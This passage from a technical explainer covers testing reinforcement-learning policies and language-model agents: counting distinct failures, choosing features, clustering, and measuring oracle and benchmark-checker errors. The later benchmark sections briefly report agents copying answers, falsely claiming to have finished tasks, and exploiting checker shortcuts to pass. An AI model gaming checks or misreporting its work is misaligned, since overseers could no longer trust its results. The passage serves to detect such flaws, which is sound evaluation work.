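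Coverage of all behaviours, including those that passed, changed much less. MAP-Elites reached 7% to 14% more cells than random testing. Its large gain in Lunar Lander came mostly from finding failures in a larger share of the cells it reached.

#### Why final states gave a different answer

Mazouni and colleagues also measured how spread out the final states of the failing runs were, using each state's average distance to its three nearest neighbours. By this measure, the failures that the quality-diversity methods found in Lunar Lander were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing.

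They suggest that the methods may have found landings in many different places that ended in a crash against the same edge. The features describe the spacecraft's first contact with the ground, but it can touch down safely away from the pad and crash later while moving towards it. Someone who wants to improve how the spacecraft lands would count these landings as different behaviours, but someone studying the final crash might count them as one.

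The measure probably accounts for part of the drop. Eleven failures spaced evenly from 0 to 10 on a line are 1 unit apart, while 101 failures spaced evenly over the same range are 0.1 apart. A method that finds three times as many failures will tend to score worse for this reason alone. The same effect could have raised MDPFuzz's score in Taxi, where it found 27% fewer failures than random testing, but those failures were up to 50% more spread out. Comparing equally large random samples from each method would be fairer.

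### How the choice of features changes the result

The choice of features determines which failures count as different. Suppose the truck's tester describes each run only by how many times the truck accelerates. The runs starting at 2 and 0 then share a cell because each has three accelerations, and the runs starting at 3 and 1 share another because each has two. The two runs with the same faulty decision are now in different cells, each with a run that went wrong elsewhere. The tester would report two distinct behaviours, neither of which would correspond to a fault.

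The count also depends on cell size. With the original two features, making each interval of braking positions two units wide puts 8 and 9 in the same interval and reduces the three cells to two.

The features can also affect which failures a search finds. Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with four pairs of features, built from measurements such as the force on the joints and how often both legs were off the ground. Depending on the pair, Novelty Search found from 90% more failing inputs than random testing to about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites found more than random testing with every pair, but only 11.5% more with the worst one. A developer who doesn't know which features matter would do better to start with MAP-Elites.

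All these experiments fix the random seed, so each start produces one run and falls into one cell. With the truck's unreliable brakes, a single start could fall into several cells.

Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues use this randomness in their 2026 journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. They run the policy repeatedly from the same start and describe its behaviour from these runs, so the tester doesn't need to choose features for the particular task. In their experiments on three environments, quality-diversity search found more varied faults without finding significantly fewer of them. The earlier paper made the stronger claim that the search also finds more failures.

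A general description like this makes it much easier to test an unfamiliar task, but it can miss distinctions that an expert would make. Suppose a tester describes each of the truck's starts by its failure rate over many runs. With unreliable brakes, the truck overruns every time from position 2 at rest and from position 1 at speed 2. The two starts would get the same description, although their faulty decisions are different.

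### Grouping failures after the search

Another approach is to collect failures first and then group them with an algorithm. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) did this in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* to evaluate their search program, Indago. Like the method of Uesato and colleagues, Indago predicts failures from the agent's training records, but it changes the starting conditions step by step until the agent seems likely to fail, rather than drawing many candidates at random.

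To compare search methods, the researchers pooled all the failures and grouped them by the path the agent took. They used k-means, which assigns each path to the nearest of k centres, and accepted a larger k only if it improved a standard measure of separation by at least 20%. A method's coverage is the share of groups in which it found at least one failure. They also measured how evenly its failures were distributed:

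evenness = −(sum over groups of ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ) / log₂ k

where ηᵢ is the share of the method's failures in group i. The value is 0% if they are all in one group and 100% if every group has the same number. For the truck's four failing starts, grouped by faulty decision, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the evenness is 95%. If a search added 40 near-copies of the start at 2, there would still be three groups, but the evenness would fall to about 20%.

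Something similar happened when Biagiola and Tonella tested a self-driving car in a simulator. Two versions of Indago differed only in their search algorithm.

| Search algorithm | Failures | Groups covered | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 42 | 70% | 13% |
| Hill climbing | 11 | 100% | 87% |

The 11 failures are more useful for learning what can go wrong. The researchers recommend hill climbing for that reason, and the genetic algorithm only if the number of failures matters more than their variety. They trained the agents further on the starts that had led to failure, and the agents learned to pass them, so the failures had been avoidable.

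#### INDAGO-Nexus

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) added a second objective to the genetic algorithm. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, looks for starts that are likely to fail and differ from those it has already selected. They call each group of paths a "unique failure". The table gives medians over 50 runs.

| Agent | Failures, INDAGO | Failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Groups, INDAGO | Groups, INDAGO-Nexus |
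|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Walking humanoid | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the parking task, the new version found about a third fewer failures but 40% more groups. For a self-driving car, it raised the number of groups by 83%, from 3 to 5.5. It also found its first failure sooner in all three tasks, by up to 67%.

The 83% figure for the driving task is less reliable than it looks, because the number of groups found varied widely between runs. The interquartile range was six groups, which is more than the median. It is also unclear how much the second objective contributed. At the end of each search, the program selects one start to test. In the parking task, it found more groups when it chose a compromise between likely failure and novelty, but in the driving task it found slightly more when it chose the start most likely to fail.

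#### When similar paths have different faults

A group of similar paths is not necessarily a group of failures with the same cause. Both Indago studies compare paths of different lengths by adding zeros to the end of the shorter ones. Here is what this does to three of the truck's runs:

| Start | Path with added zeros | Distance from the second path |
|---|---|---|
| at rest at 2 | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11 | 11.8 |
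| position 3, speed 1 | 3, 5, 8, 10, 11, 0 | 0 |
| position 0, speed 1 | 0, 2, 5, 9, 12, 0 | 5.4 |

The starts at 2 and 3 lead to the same faulty decision, but the added zero puts their paths far apart. The path from 3 is much closer to the path from 0, which leads to a different faulty decision. Aligning the paths at the end instead of the start would fix this example, but not all others.

*Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing self-driving cars, first removes duplicate failures and then groups the rest. The researchers assembled about 100 similar and distinct scenarios by hand and used them to choose the distance below which two failures count as duplicates. They group the remaining failures by higher-level features of what happened in each run. Without these features, two crashes in which another car cuts in might count as different only because the cars were in slightly different positions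 across the lane.

The hand-made examples are a good idea for any tester who needs such a threshold, because they make the judgement about similarity explicit and let other people dispute particular examples. Groups may still overlap. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorts the failures of language-model agents by cause and allows a failure to fit several descriptions or none.

### Reporting a count

A count of distinct failures is reproducible only if the report includes the rule for calling two of them the same. For the truck, a short report could look like this:

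- **Tests:** every start at a whole-number position from 0 to 10 and a speed from 0 to 3, one run each, with nothing left to chance.
- **Failing inputs:** 17 of 44. By the stopping formula, 4 were unavoidable and 13 avoidable.
- **Faulty decisions:** 7 different ones in the 13 avoidable failures.
- **Behaviour cells:** 7 with an avoidable failure, using top speed and the position of first braking, in steps of 1.
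- **Causes:** 1 proposed, that the braking point ignores speed. Limiting the speed to 2 makes all 13 starts pass.

Another tester could check every number here or regroup the same failures by a different rule. For a larger task, the report should include the full list of failing starts and their seeds. If the environment is random, it should also state the number of runs per start and how the tester treated any start that fell into several cells.

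A report should also give the size of the search, preferably as a number of tests. Pang and colleagues let each search run for 12 hours, so their totals depend on the speed of the computer. The replication used a fixed number of tests for its main comparison, which separates how well a method chooses its tests from how fast it runs. Running time still matters when time is limited, so it is worth reporting separately.

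Counts based on automatic grouping need extra care because the groups can change when the data does. Biagiola and Tonella pooled the failures of every method before grouping them, which makes their comparison fair. But if someone adds another method to the pool, the groups may shift, and the original methods' coverage may change even though no one has tested them again. Group counts from two separate studies are therefore comparable only if someone regroups both sets of failures together.

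Finally, the report should include what random testing finds with the same number of tests, because a specialized method's total can look like a success without that comparison. In Taxi, random testing found more failing inputs than two of the three specialized methods. The report should also include how much the results vary when the search is repeated.

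## Checking the verdicts for errors

All the counts for the truck depend on the oracle giving the right verdict, and even its one-line comparison of position with 10 can be wrong. If the tester writes "position ≥ 10" instead of "position > 10", the oracle fails a truck that has stopped safely at 10. If the simulator's log covers only the first three steps of each run, the oracle passes the truck that starts from rest at 2, because that truck has only reached 8 when the log ends.

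Testers usually notice a wrong fail verdict quickly, because someone watches the episode to find out what happened. Wrong pass verdicts are harder to notice, since few people watch episodes that passed. The tester can look for them with the do-nothing policy described earlier or with a deliberately broken one. Applying a second, independent oracle to the same episodes also helps.

A correct verdict can also become wrong if the developer trains the policy further or the environment changes, as websites often do. To check for this, the tester can rerun a sample of old tests and count how many verdicts change.

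### Precision and recall

To measure an oracle's errors, a person labels a sample of episodes by hand and compares the labels with the verdicts. Precision is the share of reported failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the oracle reports:

precision = TP/(TP + FP)

recall = TP/(TP + FN)

TP is the number of real failures that the oracle reports, FP is the number of good episodes that it reports as failures, and FN is the number of real failures that it misses.

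Here is how the truck's faulty oracle does on the 44 starts with positions from 0 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 3.

| | Truck overruns | Truck stays on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle reports a failure | 15 | 5 |
| Oracle reports a pass | 2 | 22 |

Its precision is 15/20, or 75%, and its recall is 15/17, or about 88%.

Two of the 15 correct reports are right only by coincidence. For example, the truck that starts at position 3 with speed 1 is at 10 when the log ends and overruns one step later. The oracle reports a failure only because it wrongly treats 10 as too far. If the tester corrects the comparison but not the log, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 13/17, or about 76%. Both figures are therefore worth measuring again after every correction.

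On a larger task nobody can label every episode, so the tester labels a sample of the reported failures and a sample of the passes. Suppose an oracle reports 200 failures in 10,000 episodes. If 40 of 50 sampled failures are real, the precision is about 80%, which suggests 160 real failures among the 200. If 1 of 100 sampled passes is wrong, the oracle has probably missed about 98 failures among the other 9,800 episodes. The recall is then only 160/258, or 62%.

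Even if all 100 sampled pass verdicts are correct, the error rate among passes could still be up to about 3% by the 3/n rule. That could mean 294 missed failures and a recall of 35%. When failures are rare, measuring recall takes far more labels than measuring precision.

The labels can be wrong too, so it helps if two people label the same sample independently. When Thomas and colleagues sorted developers' posts by type of fault, their agreement was 0.546. Perfect agreement is 1, and the usual advice is to reject data below 0.667. Their agreement rose to 0.926 after they discussed their disagreements.

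### Goal checkers and metamorphic relations on the same robots

Applying two oracles to the same episodes can reveal errors in both. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) did this in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* with five models that control a robot from camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple". They used two simulated robots and four tasks.

One oracle was a goal checker, which compared the state of the objects with what the instruction required. For example, the robot passed the picking task if it kept the object lifted at least 2 centimetres for five consecutive frames.

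The other oracle consisted of five metamorphic relations. These compare the path of the robot's hand before and after a change to the test:

- The path should stay almost the same if the instruction uses a synonym, the lighting changes slightly, or an extra object appears 10 centimetres from the target.
- The path should change clearly if the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple".
- If the target moves, the path should change by a roughly matching amount.

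Valle and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to measure the difference between two paths. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

The researchers began with 1,864 source tests, all of which the goal checker had passed, and made five altered versions of each. They judged the resulting 9,320 follow-up tests with both oracles, and repeated the comparison with three thresholds for how much two paths may differ.

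| Threshold | Flagged only by the goal checker | Flagged only by the relations | Flagged by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1 m) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
| Medium (0.2 m) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| Lenient (0.3 m) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

(The paper prints 8,882 where the table has 882, but only 882 fits its total.)

The goal checker doesn't use the threshold, so it reported the same 4,295 failures each time. The relations flagged 77% of the follow-up tests at the strict threshold, 48% at the medium one and 25% at the lenient one. These percentages mostly reflect how Valle and colleagues chose the thresholds, which lie near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. A threshold near the median will flag about half of the tests however good the robots are.

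At the medium threshold, the relations flagged 59% of the tests that the goal checker marked as failed and 40% of those it marked as passed. Violations are therefore common even when the robot succeeds at its task, though more common when it fails.

Two experts watched videos of 192 failures and described what went wrong. The failures only the goal checker flagged were mostly unfinished tasks, in which the robot did not lift an object high enough or did not release it. The relations flagged more problems with how the robot moved, including detours, jerky corrections and collisions. A robot can pass the goal checker even if it knocks something over on its way.

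This is good evidence that the two oracles detect different things. It doesn't establish the precision of the relations, because the experts were explaining why the robot had failed, not judging whether it had failed.

Starting only from passing tests avoids counting failures that existed before the change, but it also means that chance may account for some of the 4,295 failures. A robot that succeeds in half of its attempts will fail about half of the reruns even if nothing has changed, and at least two of the five models generate actions from random noise. Rerunning the source tests unchanged would show how large this effect is.

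Some changes also require a different goal checker. A checker written for "pick the apple" would fail a robot that correctly obeyed "don't pick the apple", unless the tester reversed the checker's verdicts for that instruction.

### Why a violated relation is only a suspicion

Valle and colleagues describe violations as potential faults. A violation may instead occur because the robot found another good path to the apple, or because the relation does not hold for that input.

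The same thing can happen with the truck. Suppose the tester expects that moving a standing start by one unit will change the furthest position by at most one unit.

| Starts compared | Furthest positions | Relation | Does either truck overrun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 11 and 7 | violated | yes |
| 4 and 5 | 8 and 6 | violated | no |
| 1 and 2 | 10 and 11 | satisfied | yes |

The violation between 4 and 5 is a useful hint because it comes from the policy's fixed braking point, but neither run is a failure. The last row shows that a satisfied relation doesn't prove both runs are good.

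Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested a calculator with the relation that multiplying two numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase their sum. The relation held in 99% of their tests and failed when both numbers were 0. The calculator was right, so the relation needed an exception. Their method tries many random inputs and looks for patterns in the ones that violate a relation, so that a person can decide whether the program or the relation is wrong.

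The relaxations that Eniser and colleagues used are stronger because they come with a proof that the relaxed state is easier. Without such a proof, the tester can make the policy obey the relation and check whether the policy performs better.

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, tested policies for weaknesses in versions of Pac-Man and a driving simulator. Their program extracts rules from a policy, such as going north towards food when certain conditions hold. It then uses the symmetry of the game to extend a rule to other directions and forces the policy to follow the extended rule. If the reward goes up, the policy had a weakness, because it could have acted better. If the reward doesn't go up, the extended rule may have been a bad one.

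### Outdated labels and replayed failures

Several of the search methods described earlier learn from the agent's training log, whose pass and failure labels can be out of date. *DreamTest* reran many of the recorded starts with the final agent to check how many labels were still correct.

| Task | Starts rerun | Changed from failure to pass | Changed from pass to failure | Failure rate, old labels | Failure rate, new labels |
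|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Walking humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar (self-driving) | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

Only 2% to 10% of the labels changed, but failures are rare, so the changes matter much more among the failure labels. In the parking and humanoid tasks, the final agent passed more than half of the cases recorded as failures, so most of those failures were not faults of the final agent.

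The overall failure rate can also hide the problem. In the humanoid task, it barely moved because changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out.

Some of the changes may come from chance rather than further training, because *DreamTest* ran the final agent only once from each start and random events can change the outcome. Running the final agent twice from the same starts would show how many labels change by chance alone.

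A search that uses failures from the training log as starting points can also return one of them unchanged. The agent fails again, so the verdict is correct, but the failure was already known. In DonkeyCar, one such search produced an average of 36.8 failures from 50 tests, of which 33.0 were exact copies of known failures and only 3.8 were new. Choosing the most promising of 3,000 fresh candidates gave 12.2 new failures.

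*DreamTest* therefore counts a failure as new only if its start, rounded to four decimal places, differs from every failing start in the log. This removes copies but not near-copies, so the tester still has to group similar failures.

### Checkers for language-model agents

Many agents are now language models that write code, browse the web or operate desktop programs. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, and outside testers usually see them only through an interface. The oracle is typically a script that comes with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents.

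*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses the term "outcome validity" for the requirement that an agent gets a positive result exactly when it has succeeded at the task. A checker can violate this requirement by rejecting good work or accepting bad work.

#### Rejecting good work

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then edits the code to solve it. The checker then runs tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

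They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution failed if its author had chosen another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't request, such as two further repairs when it asked for only one.

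The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other problems are sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16%, are flawed. Three experts had checked every problem before it entered the benchmark in 2024, so the result also shows the risk of relying on a single round of review.

A surprising pass can reveal the same kind of flaw. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes, so it passed by drawing on memory of the original project.

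Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected its work. In another seven, the task was impossible. These 23 verdicts were wrong, an error rate of 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Five more cases remained unclear.

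The errors depended on how each benchmark checks its tasks. WebArena, which compares text, web addresses and page contents, wrongly rejected 5 of 23 results. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, and 5 of its 23 tasks no longer worked because of problems such as dead search engines and human-verification pages. WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business program, had no wrong verdicts among 24.

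#### Accepting bad work

Dong and colleagues looked only at reported failures, so their audit cannot show how often the checkers accept bad work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) looks for inflated scores in 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. Among other problems, it investigates agents that copy the answer to a science question from a source instead of working it out. A checker that compares only the final answer gives these agents the same score as agents that work out the same answer themselves.

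Whether copying is a failure depends on the condition. Looking up the answer may be fine if the user only wants the right answer, but if the benchmark is supposed to measure scientific reasoning, the checker is passing the wrong behaviour.

Ordinary software tests can also be too weak. *ProbeAgent* cites a 2024 audit, *SWE-Bench+*, that attributed about 31% of passing code changes to weak tests.

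### Validating a test before counting its failures

*ProbeAgent* tries to catch such errors before a test produces any verdicts. It has a language model build new tasks from existing benchmarks, each with its own checker and reference solution. A task has to pass two kinds of check:

1. The program runs the reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail.
2. A separate model reads the instructions and the checker, looking for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers.

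The agent under test attempts the task only after that. The passing reference solution shows that the task is solvable, as a passing policy does in Betten and colleagues' work. The agent that does nothing corresponds to the parked truck.

The program went through 1,451 rounds of building. Running the reference solution and the idle agent led to 349 rejections, and the review led to another 638. In 565 rounds the reviewer found a shortcut that would have earned a pass without the intended work. The two runs couldn't have revealed this, because neither uses a shortcut. In 323 rounds the checker did not test the result specified in the instructions, and in 255 it imposed a requirement that was not in them.

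Some errors remained. A manual audit of 20 randomly sampled finished tasks found one with a wrong expected answer, and six with either a wrong answer or an unclear output format. Six in 20 is 30%, but the sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

*ProbeAgent* also tests its explanations of failures. For example, if an agent seems to have failed because it forgot to save its work, *ProbeAgent* builds new tasks that also require saving and checks whether the agent forgets again. It tested 94 explanations on at least three new tasks each. For 20 of them, the same failure recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks, and for 48 it never recurred. A plausible explanation of a single failure is therefore weak evidence of a lasting fault in the agent.

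### How well human and model judges agree

If a script can't judge the work, testers often use another language model as the judge. That judge is also an oracle, so testers can measure its precision and recall. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, people labelled 53 records and found 38 in which the agent had copied its answer. The judge, GPT-5.5, flagged 31 records, 29 of them correctly, for a precision of 94%. It missed nine of the 38, for a recall of 76%, so counting its flags would underestimate how often agents copy.

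A single agreement figure can hide differences between types of verdict. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop an analysis when the evidence is not good enough to continue. Experts working blind confirmed its labels in 39 of 40 cases where the agent should have stopped, but in only 16 of 20 where it should have continued.

Verdicts from two model judges still need human review. The two judges used by Dong and colleagues came from different companies, and they disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 episodes. Some of these disagreements may have been only about the type, because there were many types to choose from. Two groups of people reviewed all 74 episodes, along with 30 on which the models agreed. This is a sensible use of limited human time, because the 30 extra cases can reveal mistakes that both models make.

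Agreement between models can also be misleading. *ProbeAgent* uses a model to match failures to written descriptions, and reports that a second check found 88.5% of the matches correct. But the same model did the matching and the checking, so it could have repeated its own mistakes. The human results are better evidence. Two people accepted 90.0% of the descriptions the program had assigned to 30 failures, and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions that belonged to other failures.

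The judge should also look at more than the agent's own report. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that model judges are unreliable at detecting agents that claim to have finished when they haven't. It therefore independently regrades the work and compares the result with the agent's claim, which helps separate a false claim by the agent from a mistake in the original grading.

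### Planting known faults

Planting known faults, or mutation testing, checks the tests and the oracle together. Varshosaz and colleagues planted faults in simulators and learning programs. Thomas and colleagues plant them in an agent's training, for example by ending it too soon or by changing how much later rewards count. Their program µPRL implements eight kinds of fault, all taken from mistakes that developers had reported. It works as follows:

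1. Train ten normal agents and ten faulty ones, using the same random seeds for both.
2. Run each normal agent and its faulty counterpart on the tests, and count the passes and failures.
3. Count the fault as detected in a pair if the faulty agent fails significantly more often, using Fisher's exact test at the 5% level.

The score for a set of tests is the average share of pairs in which it detects the fault. Pairs in which the normal agent did worse don't count. Thomas and colleagues also drop faults that make no measurable difference even on the episodes used in training, and faults so severe that almost any test would reveal them.

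They compared weak tests with strong ones. The weak set contained the 50 easiest of 200 random starts, and the strong set contained 100 starts that a neural network had picked as likely to cause failures.

| Task and training algorithm | Faults detected by weak tests | Faults detected by strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Cart-Pole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 31% | 77% |
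| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% |

The strong tests detected more faults in every row, usually by a wide margin. Part of their lead may come from having twice as many starts, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The gap was small in Cart-Pole because, according to Thomas and colleagues, one of the normal agents was so poor that even easy tests exposed the faults.

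Each comparison is summarized by its sensitivity, which is the difference between the two scores divided by the strong tests' score. The Humanoid agent trained with SAC has the highest sensitivity, a perfect 1.0, because the weak tests detected none of its faults, even though the strong tests detected only 17% of them. A tester who wants to know how many faults the tests would miss should look at the scores themselves.

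A planted fault can go undetected because the tests never trigger it or because the oracle passes the bad behaviour. The truck example shows how to tell these two causes apart. Suppose someone raises the policy's braking threshold from 6 to 7. Starting from rest at 0, the truck now passes through 1, 3, 6 and 10 and overruns to 13. Under the original policy it stopped at 9, so a test from this start should reveal the change. Tests that start at 1 or 2 can't reveal it, because both versions stop at 10 when the truck starts at 1 and overrun when it starts at 2.

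With the three-step log from the beginning of this section, the altered truck passes even when it starts from 0, because it has only reached 6 when the log ends. If the tester reruns the test from the same start with a complete log, the verdict changes to a failure, which shows that the error was in the oracle rather than the test.

Episodes whose correct verdicts are known can also test a checker directly. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, requires a reference run for every task to pass every check, and other runs, called forks, to fail the checks written for them. The truck's oracle needs only two such episodes: a run that stops at exactly 10, which should pass, and the run from rest at 2, which should fail. The first exposes the wrong comparison, and the second exposes the short log.
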